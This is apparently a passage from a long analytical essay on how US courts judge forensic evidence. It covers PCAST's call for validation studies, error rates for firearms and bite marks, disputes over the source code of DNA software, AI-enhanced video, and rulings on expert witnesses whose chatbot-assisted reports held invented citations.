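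Declining to decide is sometimes the right answer. Slides released by the Justice Department point out that nobody can make hundreds of identical test bullets, so some examiners may receive worse specimens and have good reason not to commit themselves. But examiners who know they are being tested can avoid errors by declining the hard pairs, then be bolder in real cases. Reporting all the categories separately, as Hicklin and colleagues do, avoids most of this dispute.

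### Tests that resemble real cases

PCAST also wanted regular proficiency tests, which measure how well individual examiners do. Many existing tests are too easy to reveal much. The president of the leading American testing firm said that "Easy tests are favored by the community." People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST therefore favoured blind tests, which managers slip into an examiner's ordinary work, much as airport security agencies send fake threats through their own checkpoints. In 2016 it did not think laboratories were ready for blind tests to be mandatory, but it hoped they would be common in large laboratories within five years.

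Blind tests can uncover problems that studies using prepared pairs of prints cannot. CSAFE (2025), a federally funded forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, describes one set of blind tests in which examiners had to search a database for each print. They made no false matches, but they concluded that 41 per cent of the prints had no match when the source was always in the database. Only two of those misses came after the software had returned the right person, so nearly all the others followed a failed search. A study that gave examiners both prints to compare would not have tested the search, which was the weakest part of the system.

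The answer options also have to be realistic. In some studies of firearms examiners, every test bullet came from one of the guns provided, so examiners could get some answers by elimination. An addendum to PCAST's report (2017) found that such "closed-set" studies had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers more than 100-fold. The Justice Department has defended the design as similar to real casework. The Innocence Project's *January 13, 2021 DOJ Statement on PCAST report* (2021) replied that this is true only if the real source is among the options, which it isn't when the suspect is innocent. A face recognition test in which the right person is always in the database would have the same flaw.

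### Testing watermarks in AI-written text

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) applies the *Daubert* factors to watermarking, a method for detecting AI-written text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to text as a language model writes it. In the simplest kind, software divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" word fragments and makes the model more likely to choose the green ones. A detector that uses the same division counts the green fragments in a text and checks whether there are too many to be explained by chance.

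The researchers tested three watermarks: KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. They generated 30 short watermarked texts with each, then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrase them. They also ran the detectors on paraphrased human writing.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts missed before paraphrasing | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
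| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Human-written controls wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

Tamim and Khan judged that all three methods pass on testability and peer review but fail on error rate and controlling standards. They judged acceptance to be partial, since researchers accept the methods but forensic practitioners do not.

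The texts were only 50 fragments long, which probably explains many of the misses. If half the vocabulary is green and $g$ of a text's $n$ fragments are green, the detector's score is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

The researchers required a score of 4 for KGW and Unigram. To reach that score, a text of 50 fragments needs 40 green ones (80 per cent), and a text of 200 needs 129 (about 65 per cent). Longer documents might therefore give much better results, and Tamim and Khan agree that somebody should test them.

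The SynthID-Text figure also depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. All 24 texts counted as misses were ones that the detector marked "uncertain". It missed none of the six texts on which it reached a verdict, but six texts are far too few to support a conclusion.

The paper opens with a defence lawyer who paraphrases a watermarked text and shows that the detector no longer finds the watermark. This does only limited damage to the evidence, because paraphrasing a copy leaves the watermark in the original. The paraphrasing results mainly show that a missing watermark is poor evidence of human authorship. False positives matter more to someone accused of using AI, and SynthID-Text's rate of 5.4 per cent is alarming. KGW had no false positives in 237 controls, but by the $3/n$ rule its true rate could still be as high as about 1.3 per cent, and possibly higher, since several controls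 may be paraphrases of the same original.

Tamim and Khan also cite an evaluation in which KGW's detection rate under the same attack was 86 per cent with one language model and 33 per cent with another. A watermark's error rate is therefore hard to use unless the expert knows which model supposedly wrote the text.

### What prosecutors and the FBI objected to

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) objected to PCAST's reasoning in a letter to Obama, arguing that some forensic methods rest on experience, not science, and so do not need validation studies. PCAST replied in its addendum that none of its critics had named another way to show that such a method gives correct answers. Some forensic scientists compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on judgment when evidence is limited. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit,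 and that no rule of evidence requires a doctor's methods to be reliable.

In its 2016 comments on the report, the FBI complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria and ignored published studies that seemed to meet them. PCAST asked for the studies and considered more than 400 papers that respondents cited, most of which it had already read. In December 2016 the Justice Department told PCAST that it had no more studies to offer, which makes the complaint about ignored studies hard to believe.

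Fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would use up money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for methods that already had good studies, but held that examiners should not testify using an untested method while objective ones were being developed.

The Justice Department returned to the subject in January 2021, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. It argued that examiners compare patterns rather than measure them, that there is no single correct way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner or case. The Innocence Project and the Union of Concerned Scientists both asked for a retraction, the latter through Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021).

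The argument about measurement seems beside the point, because a claim that two bullets came from the same gun is true or false whatever the method is called. Error rates do vary, as the department says and the gap between 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 shows. But that is a reason to test more laboratories and examiners, as PCAST had recommended, and it does not support the use of a method that nobody has tested properly.

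### Bite marks in court

Bite mark analysts compare a mark on skin with a suspect's teeth. PCAST found no properly designed black-box study of the method. The existing studies typically had false positive rates above 10 per cent, and analysts could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method so unlikely to become valid that it advised against spending much money on trying to make it so.

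Courts admitted bite mark evidence even though the method is unsound. The Innocence Project describes two men who were wrongly convicted in cases with such evidence. A jury convicted Steven Chaney even though he had his own expert. Keith Harward could not find a bite mark expert willing to contradict the prosecution's. Cross-examination and opposing experts are a weak safeguard when the experts on both sides use the same unsound method.

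Reliable counts of such rulings are scarce, but reviews of hair comparison give some idea of the scale. The Justice Department and the FBI set out to review testimony in more than 3,000 cases, and early results showed that FBI examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95 per cent of the cases where their testimony was used against a defendant at trial. Judges may also hold few hearings on such evidence. CSAFE's *Mt. Everest* summarises a survey in which judges estimated that 37.4 per cent of their past cases involved forensic evidence and 14.7 per cent had admissibility hearings.

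Precedent is part of the reason. The National Academies' guide warns judges that many rulings admitting these methods predate the critical reports and may conflict with them. It describes bite mark evidence as gradually receding, although parties still offer it. For other methods, some judges now let examiners testify but limit what they can conclude. In *United States v. Tibbs*, a 2019 case in Washington, D.C., the judge allowed a firearms expert to say only that a gun could not be ruled out as the source of a cartridge case.

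## How have US courts treated forensic software and AI tools?

Firearms and bite mark examiners compare samples by eye, as DNA analysts once did. Since the late 1990s, scientists have written software for DNA samples too complicated to compare this way, mainly mixtures from several people. This is called probabilistic genotyping because the software assigns a probability to each genetic profile (genotype) that a contributor might have. American courts have argued over the method for more than fifteen years, so their treatment of it is probably the best guide to how they will treat newer AI tools.

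### From a mixed sample to a number

Forensic laboratories look at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent, so a sample from one person should show at most two at each locus. The laboratory copies these stretches many times and plots them as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much of that DNA was present.

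A gun may carry DNA from everyone who touched it. Five alleles at one locus could mean three contributors or four, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Different people's alleles also overlap, the alleles of someone who left only a few cells may not show up, and copying the DNA creates small false peaks beside the real ones.

Two of the best-known programs are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from a New Zealand government institute. They work roughly like this:

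1. An analyst enters the peak data and an assumed number of contributors.
2. The program proposes a genotype and an amount of DNA for each contributor, and calculates how well the proposal would explain the peaks.
3. It changes the proposal slightly and tries again, many thousands of times, spending more time on proposals that fit well. (Statisticians call this Markov chain Monte Carlo.) The share of time it spends on a genotype becomes that genotype's probability.
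4. It compares these probabilities with the suspect's genotype and reports a likelihood ratio.

In simplified form, the ratio for one contributor at one locus is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{contributor has the suspect's genotype} \mid \text{peaks})}{P(\text{random person has that genotype})}.$$

Suppose the program gives the suspect's genotype at one locus a probability of 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the population has that genotype, so the ratio is 30. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so nine loci with this ratio would give $30^9$, or about 20 trillion. Moderate ratios at each locus can therefore produce a total in the trillions, but the total is reliable only if the model is right at every locus. If the model made each ratio twice as large as it should be, the total would be $2^9 = 512$ times too high.

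### Two appeals over DNA on a gun

Police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a criminal record and could not legally possess a gun. STRmix attributed 7 per cent of the DNA on the pistol, equivalent to 8 or 9 cells, to a third contributor. It calculated that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a donor than if he was not. The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts. Both thought STRmix reliable in general, but they disagreed about this sample, and she excluded the evidence.

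The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reversed Neff's decision. She had asked whether anyone other than the developer had adequately tested STRmix. The court held that the testability factor concerns only whether a method *can* be tested, and that papers in peer-reviewed journals usually satisfy the peer review factor even if the developers wrote them. It also pointed out that one of Neff's supposedly independent experts ran the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert.

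That reading of *Daubert* is generous to developers. The bruise tool would also count as testable, and PCAST wanted people with no stake in the result to run or oversee validation studies. The ruling is stronger on how closely the tests resembled the case. The Michigan police laboratory had tested STRmix on a mixture whose smallest contributor left 4 per cent of the DNA and only 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram). The smallest contributor to the mixture on the pistol left 7 per cent and 49 picograms. In a separate study of 300,000 profiles from people known not to be in a mixture, STRmix wrongly favoured including them about 1 per cent of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios.

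Judge Sutton, who wrote the opinion, also noted that the number concerned whose DNA was on the gun, not who had held it. A few cells could have reached the pistol through ordinary contact between roommates, such as shaking hands or sharing a kitchen.

In March 2026 the Third Circuit became the second federal appeals court to approve TrueAllele, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag that also held Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, defended the program at a two-day hearing. The trial judge refused to exclude the result, and Anderson pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal that decision.

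The government cited 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. The court treated his co-authorship as a subject for cross-examination. Cybergenetics had also run five unrelated programs on the same data and got similar ratios. This is decent evidence against a coding mistake, since six programs are unlikely to share one. It is weaker evidence against errors in the shared data, such as those caused by a contaminated sample.

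Perlin's evidence on error rates was less convincing. His study with Virginia's forensic science department found a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent. For a ratio as large as Anderson's, he estimated an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion. Directly supporting that estimate would take about 438 trillion comparisons without a mistake, by the $3/n$ rule, so the estimate must depend heavily on a statistical model. The chance that somebody mislabelled a swab is surely much higher. The Third Circuit repeated the estimate without objection. It also wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the presence of the suspect's DNA, but likelihood ratios are never negative, and only a ratio above 1 supports it.

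### Should the defence see the source code?

Companies often protect source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, as a trade secret. Anderson wanted TrueAllele's code, but the Third Circuit held that he was not entitled to it. His lawyers already had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code. The government had also offered them the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test it on.

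Courts have usually declined to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) counts more than fifty criminal proceedings with hearings on TrueAllele's admissibility. The parties disputed access to the source code in 24 of them, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The three exceptions were *Pickett* in New Jersey, *Ellis* in a federal court in Pennsylvania, and *Watson* in Virginia.

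| Admissibility test | Disclosure refused | Disclosure ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (state courts) | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's hybrid test | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert* (state courts) | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert* (federal courts) | 0 | 1 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference, even though *Daubert* might be expected to favour disclosure because it has courts consider testing and error rates. Only four of their cases used *Daubert*, which is very few to support this conclusion. The count also seems incomplete, since it includes no federal refusals and the trial judge in *Anderson* refused disclosure. Adding that case brings the total to 22 refusals out of 25 and slightly strengthens their conclusion.

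The researchers built their wider collection of AI cases from their own knowledge, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI-assisted legal search tools. They don't describe a separate search for TrueAllele cases. Disputes over disclosure also often end in court orders that are hard to find, so other rulings may be missing.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Judge Fasciale of the New Jersey Appellate Division, who later wrote the *Miles* opinion on face recognition, argued in detail for disclosure. Prosecutors accused Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City and used TrueAllele to link him to a revolver. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. Perlin said the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading them at ten lines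 an hour would take eight and a half years.

The court ordered access to the code under a protective order, which lets the defence study it but not share it. Other defendants would first have to show a particular need. The court reasoned that published studies describe how a method should work, but someone has to check that the code carries it out correctly. The version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than any of the validation studies, and 35 of the 36 studies involved Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies.

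The court's best example was the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code. Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert who read it, found that it did not follow the method in FST's validation studies. Other experts told the New Jersey court that a hidden function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office stopped using FST.

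The same experts counted at least thirteen coding faults in STRmix, one of which led to new likelihood ratios in 24 criminal cases. In a published response, the program's developers disputed some of what the court had heard about their software (STRmix, 2021).

Courts that refuse disclosure say that testing a program's performance is enough. The Third Circuit asked whether challengers could run tests to show that TrueAllele does not work as its maker claims. A laboratory can do this with black-box tests on mixtures of DNA from known people. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court noted that the defence expert already understood TrueAllele's method from published material.

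Anderson's lawyers also had trouble showing what they would find in the code. They cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand errors in a program of 170,000 lines. But they did not connect the average to any fault in TrueAllele. One of their experts had seen some of the code under a protective order in *Ellis*, but identified no specific fault at Anderson's hearing. The expert had wanted more access than the court in *Ellis* allowed, but Anderson never asked that court to relax its order.

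Both testing and code review seem necessary. Testing is better for measuring how often a program is wrong, because a reviewer may find a fault without knowing whether it ever changes a result. But some faults appear only with unusual samples that a test may not include, and code review is better for finding those. The FST episode shows that validation studies can miss a serious problem. Refusing access to the code because the defence has not found a fault is also somewhat circular, since the defence may need access to find one.

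Cen and colleagues propose that judges first work out the least access a party needs to make its case. The system's owner could then offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure computer, if it would reveal the same evidence. This approach suits neural networks because their behaviour depends mostly on learned numerical values, so a defendant would usually learn more by running the network on thousands of chosen examples than by having an expert read its code.

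### AI-enhanced video and face matches

In *State v. Puloka*, a triple murder case in Washington State, the defence offered AI-enhanced video. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurry footage of the shooting on an iPhone. The defence's expert processed it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the expert said the Topaz program increased the resolution and sharpened the edges of objects.

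Software of this kind learns from many examples what sharp footage looks like, then adds pixels by predicting what detail would be typical. That may be fine for restoring an old film, but it is dangerous if a jury has to decide whether a blurred hand is holding a gun, because the camera did not record the added detail.

The prosecution objected under *Frye*, and in March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. He feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the AI model worked (SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024). Film-makers used Topaz widely, but he held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, which had not accepted it (Duane Morris, *Artificial . . . evidence?*). It makes sense to discount the film-makers' approval, because they need footage to look good, while a court needs it to be accurate.

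The choice of field mattered in the DNA cases too. Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. The Third Circuit replied that only the field of forensic DNA identification counted, and it relied partly on the program's use by about 400 organisations. The New Jersey Appellate Division included computer science, because whether the code works is a question about software. The New Jersey court's choice seems better for this purpose, because forensic scientists can judge whether a program's results look right, but many have no training in finding faults in code.

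Judges have dealt with face recognition mostly in disputes about searches, arrests and disclosure. In January 2025 a Cleveland judge, Richard McMonagle, threw out evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, because police had used a match from the company Clearview AI to get a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough on its own to justify a search. Clearview states that its results are inadmissible in court. Cyber Daily reported that police said the search had found the murder weapon, and that prosecutors sought an appeal.

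Like the Kentucky ruling on wrongful arrest, this one did not decide whether a jury could hear about a match. New Jersey's appeals court went further on disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), holding that a defendant whom police had identified through face recognition was entitled to details of the search, including the software's error rates.

### Confronting a program

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The Supreme Court applies this to "testimonial" statements, roughly those people make to provide evidence for a prosecution. If the person who made such a statement does not testify, prosecutors usually cannot use it unless that person is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them. Only the accused has this right, so it would not have helped the prosecutors in *Puloka*.

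In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested a batch of suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory. Another expert read her notes and testified that the items were illegal drugs. Arizona argued that the jury heard about her notes only to help it understand his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the notes supported his opinion only if they were true. It sent the case back to the Arizona courts to decide whether her statements were testimonial.

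The same problem could arise with DNA software. An analyst using TrueAllele chooses how many contributors to assume, adjusts for damaged DNA and decides how many times to run the software. If a colleague presents the result instead, *Smith* gives the defendant a good argument that the prosecution is relying on the absent analyst's statements. But the decision does not address calculations that no human performed. Many courts hold that the confrontation right does not cover a machine's raw output, because only a person can be a witness.

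New York's highest court considered TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). Cen and colleagues report that the majority held that analysts played a meaningful part by setting the program's parameters and reviewing its results. The defendant could therefore exercise his right to confront witnesses by cross-examining Mark Perlin, the program's creator, and did not need the source code. In a separate opinion, Judge Rivera quoted Perlin's own testimony: "TrueAllele does the work, we don't."

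Questioning Perlin had some value even if Rivera was right, because Perlin designed the program and could explain why it treats a faint peak as it does. The developer of a face recognition network could describe its training and test results, but usually could not explain a particular score in the same way. Cross-examining the developer would therefore be a poor substitute for letting the defence test the network.

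## What happens when an expert witness uses a chatbot?

Laboratories usually test DNA software on known samples before they rely on it. An expert who uses a chatbot to prepare a report has seldom tested it for that job, and the judge may never learn about the chatbot unless somebody asks. American judges have mostly applied existing rules to this problem. They excluded the entire testimony of some experts who cited invented articles but let one expert keep his. These rulings are easier to reconcile if one looks at what the chatbot did for the expert.

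### Reports that the expert did not write

In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Victims sued 3M, which maintained the factory's gas detection system, and 3M paid an engineer named Autenrieth $90,000 for a 30-page report on the accident. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the victims noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

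The logs were damaging. Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Koebler, 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report (CBS News, *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*). 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs, unusually, called him to the stand themselves.

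By August 2026 the jury had found 3M 30 per cent responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal. Nobody can tell how much the prompts affected the verdict, and two similar cases also ended with 3M partly responsible.

Autenrieth's report would have been poor evidence even if every sentence in it had been true. ChatGPT would probably have written a defence of 3M whatever had caused the explosion, so we can learn almost nothing about the cause from the defence it wrote. Human experts want to please their clients, but an engineer who inspects a gas detector can at least find something the client will dislike.

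In 2023, the bankruptcy judge in *In re Celsius Network* excluded a 172-page expert report that AI had written within 72 hours. The expert had not reviewed the sources, and he took longer to read the report than the software took to generate it. Drug & Device Law, a blog that takes the defence side, argues that judges in such cases should ask who the expert really is. It reasons that courts should not let an expert parrot a program's opinion, since they do not let one expert parrot another's.

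That seems right, and it applies even if the program invents nothing. The blog also argues that AI-written reports should be inadmissible unless someone validates the algorithm, which it understands to be impossible for most language models. That view of validation is too pessimistic, because a black-box study needs only test questions with known answers. But a chatbot can do thousands of different tasks, a good score on one would not validate it for another, and nobody had tested ChatGPT on finding the causes of factory explosions.

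### A calculation that nobody could explain

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, a man complained that his aunt had mismanaged his trust by keeping a house in the Bahamas. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned by selling the house in 2004 and putting the money in a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. He could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot used or explain how it worked.

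Judge Jonathan Schopf himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf wrote that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

It was a sensible experiment, but the variation is only about 0.3 per cent, which would hardly matter to a damages award. A more serious possibility is that all three answers were wrong by a similar amount, which asking again would not reveal. Ordinary arithmetic would:

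$$\text{final value} = 250{,}000 \times (1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_n),$$

where each $r$ is the fund's return in one period. All three answers imply average growth of about 8.65 per cent a year, which anybody could compare with the fund's published record. Ranson had no need to consult a chatbot about a sum with one right answer.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that experts should verify them, and he inferred that its developers recognised the need for supervision. This exchange is very weak evidence, because a model generates statements about its own reliability in the same way as any other text.

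Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years before the trust owned the house, so Ranson's use of Copilot did not decide the case. But Schopf also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. His definition of AI covers any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence, which could include a lot of ordinary software.

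*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that no special rule was necessary. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions, and the same duty covers prompts given to a chatbot. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide what counts as AI.

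### Sources that do not exist

A Minnesota law restricts deepfakes intended to harm political candidates or sway elections. When opponents challenged the law, the state's attorney general defended it with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and an expert on AI and misinformation. Hancock had drafted the declaration with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

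In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), federal district judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was an honest mistake and did not fault Hancock for using AI in research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury without running the citation check he normally runs on academic papers. She found that the fake sources "shatter[ed]" his credibility, excluded the declaration and would not consider a corrected one. This did little harm to the state, which had a second expert. Brewster notes in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* that Provinzino refused to block the law anyway.

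A citation with invented details can also refer to a real source. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers suing the developer of the chatbot Claude wanted 25 million records of its prompts and outputs. Anthropic offered 1 million and supported this with a declaration by Olivia Chen, which relied on a real article and linked to it correctly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) reports that a lawyer at Anthropic's firm had asked Claude to format the citation. Claude changed the title and the authors, and the firm's manual check missed the errors.

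The publishers wanted the judge to strike the whole declaration. She struck only one paragraph, because a person had found the article and it was real, but she said the error undermined the credibility of the rest. She ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

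The consequences were much worse in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a federal case in Tacoma, Washington. JoAnn LeDoux, an Army nurse, blamed contaminated supplements for a positive drug test that led to her court-martial. The defence lawyers checked her side's citations one by one and gave the court tables of the false ones (Kim, 2026). In February 2026, Judge Tiffany Cartwright ordered LeDoux's lawyer to explain herself. Cartwright noted in the order that two of the expert reports contained the same citation errors (*LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc*, 2026). Two people working separately would be very unlikely to make up the same wrong author for the same article, so Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had helped to write both reports.

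LeDoux's lawyer at first "vehemently" denied using AI, but later admitted that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had produced the false citations (Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026)). In July the court fined her $3,000 and ordered her to certify in every later filing in the case that she had verified all citations (NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026)). In August it excluded an expert whose report cited invented articles. Without him, LeDoux did not have enough evidence to go to trial. The court therefore granted summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, and permanently dismissed LeDoux's claims (NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*).

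### Should fake sources sink the whole opinion?

The main ruling on the other side came in litigation over blood pressure drugs containing NDMA, a chemical linked to cancer. A toxicology report by the plaintiffs' expert, Dr. Sawyer, cited ten sources that the defence called fake. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle parts of the case, admitted the report anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* quotes his reasons: Sawyer's opinions were "otherwise the product of reliable scientific methodology", the federal rules favour admission, and judging an expert's credibility is the jury's job. The defence could cross-examine Sawyer about the citations and might recover its costs. The defence appealed, but the district judge never ruled on whether Vanaskie was right because she had already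 decided the case in the defendant's favour.

Vanaskie's position has considerable merit. A false footnote does not make a sound analysis wrong, and the plaintiffs maintained that most of Sawyer's errors were in two pages of background. Exclusion can also punish the client for someone else's carelessness, as it did in *LeDoux*. A jury that hears an expert admit to citing nonexistent articles will probably discount the testimony even if the judge allows it.

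The argument for exclusion is that a judge cannot check most of an expert's reasoning but can check whether an article exists. If the checkable parts of a report are false, there is less reason to trust the rest. The defence also alleged that Sawyer had first testified that he had read the nonexistent articles, and that he had taken wording directly from them. If so, the articles were more than background to his report.

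Each side has relied on rules that do not quite fit. Provinzino was deciding whether to suspend a law before trial, a stage at which courts relax Rule 702 and the judge decides whom to believe, so it made sense for her to ask about Hancock's credibility. But the Tacoma court used her phrase about shattered credibility to exclude an expert under Rule 702 itself, which concerns the reliability of the opinion. On the other side, Vanaskie's appeal to the rules' liberal spirit does not fit well with the 2023 amendment, which emphasizes the judge's own screening.

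A better test might be to delete the invented sources and ask whether the remainder satisfies Rule 702. The *Concord* ruling comes close to this. For Sawyer, the answer would depend on whether his opinion about the cause of the cancers needed those articles, a point the two sides disputed. But deleting the sources would not be enough if an expert had lied about reading an article, because the court also has only his word for how he reached the rest of his opinion. In that case, I expect exclusion would be safer.

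### When the opinion came first

An expert's use of a chatbot matters much less if the expert has already reached an opinion. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), the head of an axe came off and hit the plaintiff in the face. His expert, who had decades of manufacturing experience but no engineering degree, wrote that a pin should have held the head to the handle. He then asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head, and its answer agreed with his. After a *Daubert* hearing, the judge saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025, *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*).

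The ruling easily passes the deletion test, since the opinion would be the same without ChatGPT. But the ruling depends on the order of events, because an expert who sees the chatbot's answer first may find reasons to agree with it. The saved chat and a dated draft would be better evidence of that order than the expert's memory. ChatGPT's agreement also adds little support, as ChatGPT may just be repeating common advice about hammers.

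### The working rules

| Case | What the AI did | Did the opinion depend on it? | Checking and disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Celsius* (2023) | Wrote the report | Yes | Expert did not review the sources | Report excluded |
| *Weber* (2024) | Cross-checked damages | Unclear | Use emerged in testimony; expert could not recall the prompts | Figures rejected, mainly for other errors |
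| *Kohls* (2025) | Helped with drafting and invented two articles | Expert stood by his claims without them | No citation check; admitted after a challenge | Declaration excluded |
| *Ferlito* (2025) | Confirmed a finished opinion | No | Expert explained his use at a hearing | Testimony admitted |
| *Concord* (2025) | Formatted a citation | No | Manual check failed; admitted after a challenge | One paragraph struck |
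| Sawyer report | Helped to find literature | Disputed | Inadequate check; admitted under questioning | Report admitted |
| 3M trial (2026) | Wrote most of the report | Yes | Opponents obtained the logs | Opponents called the expert |
| *LeDoux* (2026) | Supplied false citations | Court found the opinions unreliable | No check; lawyer first denied using AI | Expert excluded and case dismissed |

Apart from the 3M verdict, these are rulings by trial-level judges, and none binds courts across the country. The sample is also skewed. Opponents uncovered the problem in at least five of the eight cases, and the table omits experts whose use of AI nobody noticed. Still, the cases support four working rules.

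The expert must have reached the opinion through independent judgment and be able to defend it without pointing to the chatbot. Autenrieth's report did not meet this standard, but the axe expert's opinion did.

The expert has to confirm that each cited source exists and supports the claim, and check any calculations. Brewster warns that using a second AI tool to do the checking may be circular.

**Disclosure.** Schopf wanted lawyers to volunteer the use of AI, but elsewhere the other side may have to ask. In May 2026 a federal court ordered disclosure in a suit by the Conservation Law Foundation, whose expert, Dr. Oreskes, had used AI to narrow down the defendants' documents. The court treated this step as part of her method, according to The Initial Report's *Supplemental · No. 03* (2026). Twigger (2026) calls the order the first federal ruling on whether the other side can see an expert's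 prompts. The order was a brief docket entry without a full opinion, so other judges may give it limited weight.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. Provinzino suggested that this may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. Brewster adds that lawyers could use the expert's contract to limit AI use. But questioning the expert would not have caught the error in *Concord*, because a lawyer introduced it, and in *LeDoux* the lawyer herself had helped to prepare the reports. Experts therefore need to check the final version before the lawyers file it.

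### An expert who cannot repeat the calculation

Suppose an economist has to estimate the profits a company lost after a fire. She gives a chatbot five years of accounts, and it estimates $4.2 million and cites twelve sources. She reads all twelve, saves her prompts, and tells her own lawyer and the other side what she did. When she repeats the request twice, she gets $3.6 million and then $4.9 million, and she cannot work out how the chatbot reached any of these figures.

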